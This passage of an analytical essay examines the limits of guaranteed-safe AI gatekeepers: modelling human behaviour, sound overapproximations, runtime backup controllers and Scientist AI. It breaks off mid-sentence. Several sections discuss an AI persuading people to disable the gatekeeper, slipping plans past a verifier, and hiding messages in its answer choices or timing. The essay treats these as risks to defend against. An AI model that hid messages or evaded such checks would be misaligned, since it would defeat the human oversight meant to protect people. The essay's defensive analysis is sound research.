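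Two of the three groups prefer long visits to punctual ones, two prefer punctual visits to low costs, and two prefer low costs to long visits. Whichever specification the agency chooses, a majority would rather have another. Deliberation might change some people's minds, and Ammann is also interested in mathematical bargaining methods for finding a compromise. But somebody still has to choose the method, and that choice can determine which specification is adopted.

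Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This would be a large improvement on letting engineers decide alone, but it deals mainly with the specification, and the pressure to standardise comes mostly from the world model. For example, clients might agree after a long discussion that visits should start on time, without anyone telling them that carers would have to leave after 30 minutes to make the proof work.

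Another of ARIA's aims could add to the pressure. Ammann wants proofs to remain trustworthy when organisations share them, so that a regulator could accept a company's safety case. The regulator and every company would then need compatible definitions of a visit and a late start, much as grain merchants needed common grades. ARIA also funds Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute to build a research field on "better formal models of society". Better models could reduce the need to simplify people's lives, or more organisations could conclude from them that society is ready for gatekeepers.

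Ammann recognises the wider danger. She raises two open questions: whether institutions can absorb this technology without losing the channels people use to keep those institutions aligned with their interests, and what would keep decisions open to challenge. For the care agency, a good answer would probably include a way for clients to complain about the model as well as about late visits, and someone with the authority to change the model.

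### Does writing down practical knowledge preserve it?

ARIA also wants AI to help people express what they know, including knowledge that is tacit or spread across several people. An AI might interview the carers about why they sometimes stay longer. One of them might explain that she worries when a kitchen is unusually tidy, because it can mean the client has stopped cooking. The agency could add this to the model and plan longer visits for such clients. This would be much better than the 30-minute rule, and it would weaken the third step of the argument by making the carers' behaviour easier to model.

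Some practical knowledge loses little when it is written down. Scott recounts the advice that Native Americans gave settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Anyone can follow this rule, and it works better than a fixed date because the leaves come out later in a cold spring. A model could use soil temperature instead of the leaves and work almost as well.

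Another of his examples is harder to convert. In a Malaysian village where Scott lived, red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa knew that small black ants were their enemies and that the black ants would lay eggs in dried, curled-up palm leaves. He set out leaves, waited several weeks until they were full of eggs, and leaned them against the tree. The black ants hatched and drove the red ones away. Anyone could now put this method in a manual, but Mat Isa was able to invent it because he had spent many years watching ants, and readers of the manual would not gain that experience.

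Elicitation therefore preserves much of what people have already learned, but not their ability to learn more. If the carers follow the rule about tidy kitchens and no longer have time to look around, they are less likely to notice the next warning sign. The rule may also go out of date, for example if clients start ordering meals to their door and a tidy kitchen no longer means much. A runtime monitor might detect that visits no longer match the model, but someone who knows the clients would have to work out why.

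To preserve that ability, the agency has to let carers depart from the plan and accept a less efficient schedule. It could allow visits to start up to 40 minutes late and schedule eleven a day instead of twelve. The guarantee would then hold as long as a carer's extra time added up to no more than 40 minutes in a day, and she could spend those minutes wherever she thought they were needed. Clients might well prefer this, but they can say so only if the agency consults them about how carers work as well as how late a visit may be.

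## Can social and economic life be modelled well enough to support a guarantee?

There would be much less reason to simplify people's work and habits if AI could model them accurately as they are. AI now predicts many kinds of human behaviour well and forecasts public events about as well as the best human forecasters. But a gatekeeper's verifier also needs a limit on how wrong those predictions can be.

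### Average accuracy and bounds on error

Suppose a council wants an AI to run its emergency accommodation, and the safety specification requires a room for every family who asks. Each afternoon a model predicts how many families will ask that night. Model A is off by one family on 99 nights out of 100, but on the other night 40 more families come than it predicted. Its average error is (99 × 1 + 40)/100, or 1.39 families. Model B is off by five families every night, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

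Model A is more accurate on average, even if the council squares the errors before averaging them, which gives about 17 for A and 25 for B. But if both models predict 50 families, the council would need to prepare 55 rooms with B and 90 with A. If it prepared only 51 with A, it would run short on about one night in a hundred, and its chance of getting through a year without a shortage would be 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3%.

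The average squared error limits how often large errors can happen, but only weakly. If it is 17, errors of 40 or more can occur on at most 17/1,600 of nights, or about 1.1%. To guarantee a chance of shortage below one in a million by this reasoning alone, the council would need about 4,100 spare rooms, which would be far too expensive.

Model B supports a better guarantee only if somebody knows that its error can never exceed five. Several years of records would not establish this. For the battery, engineers have physical reasons to expect a limit on how far the charge can drift. The council would need a similar reason to rule out 200 families arriving on the same night, which a fire in a tower block could cause.

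### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt to find out how well anyone can predict individual lives had disappointing results. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Over many years, interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited the children's homes.

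Competitors received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and persistence, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half. The organisers kept some of the answers secret until the end so that nobody could fit a model to them.

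The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

On the R² scale, a perfect model scores 1 and guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was √0.8, or 89%, of the error from guessing the average, and for the other four outcomes it was about 97%. A simple model with only four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many teams.

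For eviction and job loss, the errors were small for families who did not experience these events and large for families who did. As with parole, a model can be accurate about the group as a whole without identifying the families who will lose their homes, the very families a specification about eviction is meant to protect.

The competition took place in 2017, and AI has improved enormously since then. Whether better AI would help depends on where the errors came from. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error into two parts:

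E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything on record about the person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The second is how far the prediction is from their average outcome. A better algorithm can reduce only the second part.

To find out what was missing from the records, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best algorithm predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood, but her father died after the period the data covered. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually left school. A boy's grades collapsed during the one term he took classes online from the basement, where he often played video games. Another girl did well partly because an elderly neighbour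 had got her ready for school every morning, which the survey questions did not cover.

Collecting more variables would help with the neighbour, but each one would make the patterns harder to learn. Even if the existing variables were all yes-or-no questions, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A modern language model can add knowledge from outside the data, which may reduce the second kind of error, but it still couldn't predict when Bella was nine that her father would die.

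Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for this kind of task, but they suggest that very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception. This favours a gatekeeper that can check its decisions every night, as the council's could. It helps little with decisions whose effects may last for years, such as placing a child in foster care.

### People respond to policies

Even an accurate model of people can fail when someone uses it to choose a policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists could not judge new policies by relationships found in old data, because people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect. Economists call this the Lucas critique. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. If firms expect a temporary credit, they may postpone purchases until it starts and hurry to buy before it ends. Data from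 a period with a permanent credit would not show this.

The council could run into the same problem. Suppose its records show that about 50 families ask for a room each night. If it announces that every family who asks will get one, families who have been sleeping on a relative's sofa may start asking too. The old records don't show how many such families there are, so the announcement could bring in more families than the council has rooms for, and the guarantee would fail.

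A verifier assesses a policy before anyone carries it out, so its world model has to describe how people would behave under that policy, not the previous one. This is easy when modelling a battery, because an expected rule change doesn't affect how it charges. Lucas proposed modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. That would also help a gatekeeper, but only if preferences are stable and economists can measure them well enough.

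### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also affect the outcome by influencing a decision. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges more interest to people it expects to default. The extra interest makes the loan harder to repay, so more of them default.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and the bank charges more for predicted risk, so that each percentage point it predicts adds 0.4 points to the true default rate. The bank trains its first model on old loans, and the model predicts 6%. When the bank sets interest rates using this prediction, 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4% of borrowers default. If the specification limits defaults to 8%, a verifier that relied on the first model would approve a policy that breaks the limit. The bank then retrains the model, which now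 predicts 8.4%, and 9.36% of borrowers default. After a few more rounds the predictions settle at 10%, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has settled in this way *performatively stable*. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be that model's loss, a measure of its error on case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

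θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ*).

This means that no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that θ* brings about, so retraining would produce the same model again.

The researchers prove that a stable model exists, and that repeated retraining finds it, if the model affects the data weakly enough. Suppose changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most εd. The proof requires ε to be less than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards and β measures how quickly its slope can change. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, the 0.4 must be less than 1. If each point of predicted risk added 1.1 points of true risk, the predictions would rise from 6% to 12.6% to 19.9%, and keep rising until the bank stopped lending to the group.

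A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes more complicated versions, with several interacting predictors or with people who lose trust after a bad prediction. Each version needs its own assumption that people's responses are regular enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a suitable form of retraining can succeed even when the model's influence is very strong, provided the data also contain a stable signal. The model then converges to the direction of that signal, but a gatekeeper that has to keep defaults below 8% also needs to know the size of the effect.

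A performatively stable model can still be useless for safety. The bank's final prediction of 10% is correct, but 10% is above the limit, and the bank discovers this only after borrowers have defaulted. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A recession would change how many borrowers default even if the bank did not change its model.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

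Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explains why planners cannot gather all the knowledge they need. He contrasts scientific knowledge, which a group of experts can collect, with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper may earn a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Statistics miss this kind of knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, like the practical skill that Scott calls metis.

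Markets can use such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of people use less tin without knowing why it is scarce. A gatekeeper could also read the price, but could not tell from it whether a closed mine will reopen next week, and a guarantee about next month's supply may depend on that.

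Hayek was arguing against central planning, but a gatekeeper does not have to plan an economy. If the specification is only that a supermarket's AI must never order more than the warehouse can hold, nobody has to know why customers want tinned tomatoes. His argument applies more strongly to a specification about the combined result of many people's decisions, such as that no town may run out of bread.

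Hayek also gives reason to doubt Ammann's expectation that people become predictable in large numbers. He denies that the law of large numbers explains why economic totals are so steady. He thinks goods keep flowing because people deliberately adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. Bread deliveries to a town might therefore be steady for years and then become erratic once an AI takes over the ordering and a gatekeeper blocks purchases from any supplier outside its model. The earlier records would not show this risk, because they would come from a time when a shopkeeper could phone another baker.

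### Does AI weaken Hayek's argument?

People have long hoped that computers could solve this problem. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 to help them allocate resources. The essay argues that even a superintelligence would need prices.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can turn local knowledge into data that a company's headquarters can own and copy, and because it lets headquarters process much more information. They cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters was already using software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples.

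Their model compares a company that headquarters controls with one that leaves control to N local managers. Headquarters can coordinate at most K of the local businesses. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager who works alone can realise a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. If the managers are alike and their knowledge is transferable, central control is more efficient whenever

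λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, coordination makes extra effort worth 50% more, and α is 0.2. The condition holds once headquarters can coordinate at least 81 cafés. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, leaving them in control is better in the model, as Hayek would expect.

This argument is about which arrangement creates more economic value, and it does not establish how large a central model's errors can be. A café chain can increase its profits by forecasting demand better on most days, even if it is badly wrong on a few. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI trained on past data can fail in the "long tail" of rare situations, which they say is "precisely where safety-critical errors matter most". They expect this weakness to shrink as AI gets more data and learns to generalise from fewer examples, but a guarantee has to cover the rare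 cases.

Goldfarb argues in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI could just as well move control away from headquarters. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at the centre, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while local shops often follow a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies. If control becomes more dispersed, a gatekeeper's model of an industry would have to include more independent decision-makers, each better equipped to act unexpectedly.

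AI might also reduce the supply of new local knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a model in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. AI recommendations replace some of that effort. A company could then have an excellent record of what its managers knew when it installed the system, but fewer people who would notice when it goes out of date.

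### AI that simulates and forecasts people

The most favourable evidence comes from AI that predicts people directly. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person might. On a standard social survey, it matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves when they retook the survey two weeks later. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

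These are impressive results about individuals, and the interviews gave the AI much richer information than most records contain. But answering a survey has no consequences for the participant. A landlord might say in an interview that he would never evict a family with children, then do it when his mortgage payments go up. The tests also don't show how people would behave after years of living under a policy that an AI had chosen.

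AI has improved even faster at forecasting events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the best bots. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Their lead then fell to 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

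The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranks above them on questions from prediction platforms, and these questions often require judgement about one-off events.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes this comparison. The company objects that the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024 and that few of the questions concern new situations with little data. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. These are reasonable objections to ForecastBench, but they don't explain the results on Metaculus, which collects new human forecasts for each tournament and hides them from the bots.

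### Aggregates, individuals and rare events

The forecasting results are most encouraging for totals. Tesla's deliveries are the sum of many separate purchases, and Lundberg and colleagues agree that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals vary a lot. A gatekeeper could probably give a useful guarantee about how many families will need rooms next week, if the council keeps some rooms spare and doesn't change the rules in a way that alters who asks.

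Success at forecasting public events is weak evidence that an AI can forecast private ones. Thousands of journalists and analysts write about Tesla and OpenAI, and a bot can read their work before it makes a forecast, but nobody was writing about Bella's family. An AI might do better if it could read her mother's messages and her school's files, but many people would object to that, and the council would need a legal right to the data.

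A good forecasting record is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a gatekeeper approves n plans and all of them are safe. If each plan has a probability p of failing and the cases are independent, the probability of a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Even after a perfect record on 99 plans, the same as the number of questions that professionals and bots both answered in spring 2026, the failure rate could still be about 3%.

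To show in this way that the failure rate is below one in a million, the council would need about three million nights without a failure, or more than 8,000 years. A thousand councils could collect that many nights in a little over eight years. But a cold winter or a sharp rise in rents would affect most of them at once, so their records would provide much less evidence than three million independent nights.

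## Can a gatekeeper allow for human behaviour without predicting it?

A gatekeeper may not need to predict what people will do. Its model can cover everything they might do, and the verifier can check that the AI's plan is safe in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, where they doubt that a model can be both accurate and easy to interpret. A set of possibilities is easy to interpret, even if it doesn't show which one will happen.

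### Sets instead of forecasts

A model of this kind is a *sound overapproximation*. Let R be the set of things that can happen after the AI takes some action, and let M be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if R ⊆ M for every situation and action. If the verifier shows that the specification holds for everything in M, it must also hold for everything in R, even if nobody knows exactly what R is.

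If M leaves out something that could happen, the gatekeeper may approve a dangerous plan, whereas including something that could never happen may only lead it to refuse a harmless one. Ammann describes the same trade-off in logical terms, saying that everything the model implies has to be true, but the model doesn't have to imply everything that is true.

Computer scientists call a choice *nondeterministic* when the model attaches no probabilities to it. A probabilistic model of a coin assigns heads a probability of one half, while a nondeterministic model only lists heads and tails as possible outcomes. Under the nondeterministic model, a plan has to be safe even if an opponent who has read the plan chooses how the coin lands. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a mixture of the two. Each person may have any behaviour profile from a set, a profile can include chance, and the verifier has to check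 that the specification holds for every profile.

The mixture of probability and nondeterminism matters because treating everything as nondeterministic would rule out nearly every plan. The air molecules in a room could all drift into one corner and suffocate the people in it, and without probabilities the verifier could not treat this as less likely than a fire. A commenter on the 2022 draft that Dalrymple posted as davidad describes the hope as keeping enough probability for some useful plans to pass, and enough worst-case reasoning to catch whatever a hostile AI tries to get past the verifier. The commenter thought that if this works, there should be a toy example small enough for anyone to see it working, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and planned to produce one.

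### A power line and the homes it supplies

Suppose a line can carry at most 100 megawatts (MW) to a district with 20,000 homes and a bank of batteries, and an AI decides how fast to charge the batteries. Engineers can model the line and the batteries in detail. About the households they say only that together they draw between 40 and 70 MW. If h is household demand and c is the charging rate, the verifier has to show that

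h + c ≤ 100 for every h from 40 to 70.

In the worst case the households draw 70 MW, so charging at up to 30 MW is safe whatever they do. The gatekeeper combines a strong model of the machinery with a very weak model of the people. This wastes some capacity. On a night when the homes draw only 45 MW, the gatekeeper refuses another 25 MW of charging that the line could have carried.

Now suppose the AI sets the price of electricity every hour. Households may put off the washing when power is expensive and run everything when it is cheap, so the engineers can say only that demand will be between 20 and 110 MW. Charging the batteries is no longer safe, and neither is leaving them idle, because the homes alone could overload the line. To rule out an overload, the batteries would have to supply 10 MW at every moment, which they could do only until they ran down. The guarantee that every approved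 charging plan is safe still holds, but it is *vacuous*, because the gatekeeper never approves one.

In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. That dismissal is too strong for the line with a fixed price, where a crude model still gives a useful permission to charge, but it seems much more plausible once the households respond to the AI. Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and the monitor checks whether it is.

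The engineers can try to rescue the guarantee by narrowing the range.

| Arrangement | Household demand (MW) | Safe charging (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 40 to 70 | Up to 30 |
| AI sets any price | 20 to 110 | None |
| AI may move the price by at most 5p, and trials suggest that each penny shifts demand by at most 2 MW | 30 to 80 | Up to 20 |
| AI sets any price, but a device in each home cuts it off above 4 kilowatts | 0 to 80 | Up to 20 |

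The last two arrangements allow the same amount of charging. In one, the engineers have learned something about the households, while in the other, the households can no longer cook dinner while the car charges. The proof is equally good in both cases, which is one reason there is pressure to control what people do.

The choice of range can itself depend on a prediction about people. A home with a 100-amp fuse at 230 volts can draw 23 kilowatts, so 20,000 homes could draw 460 MW. An engineer who sets the upper limit at 70 MW is predicting, very safely, that most people will never switch on everything at once. A nondeterministic model therefore still needs a forecast of what people will never do. This is often easier than forecasting what they will do, but the errors that matter are then the rare ones, about which ordinary records contain the least evidence.

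### When large numbers justify a narrow range

Suppose 10,000 of the homes have a 7-kilowatt car charger, and each is running at a given minute with a probability of 20%. If the owners decide independently, the chargers draw 14 MW on average, with a standard deviation of

7 kW × √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 280 kW.

The chance that the chargers draw more than 15.4 MW, which is five standard deviations above the average, is less than one in a million. All of them together could draw 70 MW, so independence lets the engineers plan for nearly 55 MW less.

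If the engineers know only that the probability is between 10% and 30%, the verifier can check the worst case, 30%. The average is then 21 MW, and the one-in-a-million limit is about 22.6 MW. This calculation uses a range for what the engineers don't know about people's habits and probability for random variation from minute to minute. The result is far more useful than 70 MW and doesn't depend on an exact forecast.

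Now suppose all the owners install the same app, which starts every car at once when power is cheap. Each charger still runs 20% of the time and the average is still 14 MW, but the total is now either 0 or 70 MW. The standard deviation is 28 MW, a hundred times what it was, and the range has to extend to 70 MW. If only 2,000 owners use the app and the rest decide for themselves, the engineers have to allow for 14 MW from the app's users and about 12.5 MW from everyone else.

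An AI that sets one price for the whole district can have the same effect as the app, because every household gets the same signal at once. The assumption that households act independently is therefore least reliable where the AI has the most influence.

### Persuasion

An AI that talks to people can change how they behave, and therefore which behaviour the model has to include. This difficulty underlies the request under Ammann's post for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A person whom an AI has persuaded might do almost anything, including switching off the gatekeeper. If the model includes that possibility, the gatekeeper cannot approve any conversation. If the model leaves it out, the engineers have assumed that the AI cannot persuade anyone to switch off the gatekeeper, which is what they needed to prove.

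Dalrymple tries to remove the AI's reason to persuade anyone. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes to penalise a plan for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. This penalty alone could backfire, because an AI might control people to keep them on the expected course. Partly for this reason, he wants the model to be largely agnostic about human behaviour. With such a model, he argues, the most effective way to limit the worst-case divergence is to leave people alone.

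The power line example roughly shows how uncertainty can help. Suppose lower evening demand would help the AI meet its goal. If its model predicts that a certain message will reliably make households use 20 MW less, a search for good plans will find that message. If the model instead says that demand may be anywhere from 40 to 70 MW whatever the AI writes, the search won't favour plans that include the message.

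But an AI with no reason to manipulate people may still affect them by what it says. If the AI announces a cheap hour because the batteries are full, demand might jump to 90 MW. That would mean the model was unsound, and the verifier could not have detected this. A commenter on Dalrymple's list raises the related problem that any useful AI will have countless side effects on the future, so a definition of divergence has to permit those and still forbid propaganda. Dalrymple names the quantity to penalise but does not define it.

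### A cap on what the AI can communicate

Another commenter under Ammann's post suggests doing without most of psychology by assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits and limiting the AI to such messages. The idea builds on a proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* for stopping an AI from hiding messages in its answers. The gatekeeper would require a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give the answer or decline, which is a choice of one bit, however long the answer is. Directions for the shortest route across a country may fill a page, but if only one route is shortest, the AI can't hide a message in its choice of route. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can carry 10 bits. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on the AI's freedom to choose among answers. Dalrymple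 would also limit the complexity of the plans that people take from a powerful AI.

Suppose people fix the list of acceptable answers in advance, and each answer has at most a one in a billion chance of being manipulative. If the cap is N bits, the AI can choose among 2ᴺ answers, so the chance that at least one of them is manipulative is at most 2ᴺ/10⁹. For 10 bits this is about one in a million. For 30 bits the bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word reply contains something like 1,000 bits, and a cap high enough to allow a chatbot's replies would give no guarantee either.

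The one-in-a-billion figure is also a claim about psychology, and nobody has measured it. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value of N, and suggests using the first few bits to find a better one. A good value would probably depend on the period too, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute seem more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. Information can also leak in other ways. If an AI can choose among 16 distinguishable delays before it answers, it gains another four bits, so the system would have to release every answer on a fixed schedule. Researchers could also pick up messages when they inspect the AI's internal workings.

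Even a perfectly enforced cap limits only the AI's freedom to choose its words, not what follows from them. If the operator of a dam has promised to open the gates when the AI answers yes, a one-bit answer can flood a valley. If a million voters each ask one yes-or-no question, every answer is within the cap, but the AI has a million bits with which to influence the election. The one correct answer to a question may be a recipe for poison. The cap looks like a good defence against hidden messages in timetables, proofs and engineering designs, but it doesn't model what people do with the answers.

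### Guarding boundaries

A specification could state what the AI must not do to people, instead of covering everything people might do. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings and is not just the system's own opinion. His examples include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border.

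In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives a mathematical definition. He divides the world into the system's interior V, the part of its boundary through which it acts (A), the part through which it perceives (P), and the environment E. *Infiltration* is the influence of the environment on the system that does not pass through perception. At each moment it is

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the interior and the actions one step later. The expression gives the number of bits that someone would learn about V′ and A′ from E if they already knew V, A and P. Critch then combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them.

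Suppose the system is one of the homes, and the AI secretly switches its heating on or off by remote control each hour, according to a coin flip. Someone who knew everything about the home and everything its occupants could perceive would still learn one bit from each command, so the infiltration is one bit an hour. If the AI instead shows the occupants a price and they decide about the heating, someone who knows the price they saw learns nothing more from the AI's command, so the infiltration is zero. A gatekeeper could allow the second arrangement and forbid the first without predicting what the occupants will do.

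Dalrymple hopes boundaries will let a gatekeeper allow for human behaviour without predicting it. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries would not be enough, and that people would have to specify some other things, such as clean air and water, separately.

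The heating example also exposes a weakness in the definition. A price so high that the family sits in the cold produces no infiltration, and neither does a lie, because both reach the occupants through their eyes and ears. Critch does not count a crossing as a violation if it respects the system's own way of deciding. His example is two single-celled organisms that each open up to exchange DNA. But a pensioner who lets in a fraudster has also decided to open the door. The definition works much better for detecting violence and poison than for telling an honest argument from a manipulative one.

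The infiltration measure can also miss direct control. If the AI always switches the heating off at nine, observing the command gives no new information, so the measured infiltration is zero. To detect the control, engineers would have to ask what would happen if the command were different, which requires a causal model of the home as well as a record of events.

A gatekeeper could also block actions that people have consented to. Dalrymple points out that if it protected skin too strictly, it would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour, even if the patient had agreed to the operation. Avoiding this requires rules for opening a boundary by agreement, and he says he doesn't yet see how to supply the mathematics for them.

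The amount of modelling an AI needs depends heavily on whether it must only respect boundaries or also defend them. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects statements in which Dalrymple (davidad) imagines a "night watchman", an AI that protects everyone's boundaries and does little else. It would prevent violence and pandemics but would not cure cancer, which happens inside a person's boundary. To prevent violence, it would have to anticipate or restrain the people who might commit it, so it would again need a model of human behaviour. His 2022 draft is less demanding for an initial period, when only the effects of the AI's own actions would count towards its score.

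Institutions are harder to protect than bodies because they have no physical boundary like skin. A commenter on the dialogue notes that property rights and the powers of a town vary with law and custom, and that even bodily boundaries require decisions about degree, such as how much alcohol someone may serve a guest. To guard a company's boundary, a gatekeeper would in practice have to enforce some legal definition of it. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* raises the objection that no finite list of prohibitions would keep humanity safe. That seems right if the list has to cover every danger, but a rule against entering people's homes can be worth enforcing even if it does not cover prices.

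### Checking only that a backup can recover

Engineers already allow for human behaviour without predicting it when they have a good enough backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes such *simplex* designs, in which a backup controller takes over just before the system would violate a safety limit. In a system that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The monitor checks whether this manoeuvre would still work, and that check does not depend on what the pilot is trying to do.

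In the original design, somebody has to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. At each step, their system does the following:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that begins with this command and ends in something safe, such as a car stopping at the side of the road.
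3. A checker tests whether the sequence would keep the system safe for ever, under every disturbance in a given set.
4. If the sequence passes, the checker stores it and carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the checker carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The safety proof shows that if the checker starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with other safe ones, it always has a safe one to follow, however bad the two controllers are. Mehmood and colleagues note that a checker could achieve this by rejecting everything, which would again make the guarantee vacuous. They therefore prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way back to safety and the backup and checker are as good as possible. In simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16s caused a collision. With the checker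 in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

No people were reacting to the AI in that simulation, but a modeller can include people's behaviour among the disturbances. With this design, that behaviour only has to be bounded over a shorter time. In the example of the AI that sets prices, demand could be anywhere between 20 and 110 MW, but the meters now show 60 MW. The backup can stop the charging and, if demand later comes close to the line's limit, disconnect some streets. Either takes a minute. If household demand can rise by at most 8 MW in that minute, the AI may charge at up to 32 MW for now, because 60 + 8 + 32 = 100 MW, the line's limit. The engineers no longer have to know how people respond to prices over a whole evening.

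They still need the 8 MW figure, but the app that starts 10,000 cars at once could add 70 MW within seconds. The backup also protects only the line. If the specification requires that no home lose power, disconnecting streets violates it, and the AI again has no safe way to charge.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which combines the same idea with models that make stronger or weaker assumptions. The car follows a full rulebook in the situations its designers planned for. In other situations, a backup maintains a smaller core of safety rules and assumes less about its surroundings. For example, the main model might assume that other drivers stop at red lights, while the backup's model allows for a driver who doesn't.

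Persuasion is again hard to handle this way, since no command can restore people's earlier beliefs. But an institution can sometimes make the consequences reversible. Suppose an AI sells insurance, and every customer may cancel within a fortnight for a full refund. A gatekeeper could check that the refund is always available without predicting who will buy or why. It would still have to assume that misled customers find out within the fortnight, and an AI good enough at misleading them could make that assumption false.

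## Do gatekeepers with weaker guarantees escape the limit?

A gatekeeper could estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, without proving anything, and block the action if the estimate is too high. People can make such estimates about almost anything, including whether a customer will regret buying insurance, so the need for formal models may limit only the gatekeepers that offer proofs.

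The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped define guaranteed safe AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

### How Scientist AI would judge an action

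Suppose an AI at a waterworks asks to open a valve for ten minutes to add water to a tank. The tank holds 10,000 litres, the gauge reads 7,000, and the valve lets through at most 200 litres a minute. By these figures, the tank will end up with at most 9,000 litres, so a proof-based gatekeeper approves. But the gauge normally flickers, and its reading has not changed for three hours, so it may be stuck.

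Scientist AI would deal with the request in roughly these steps:

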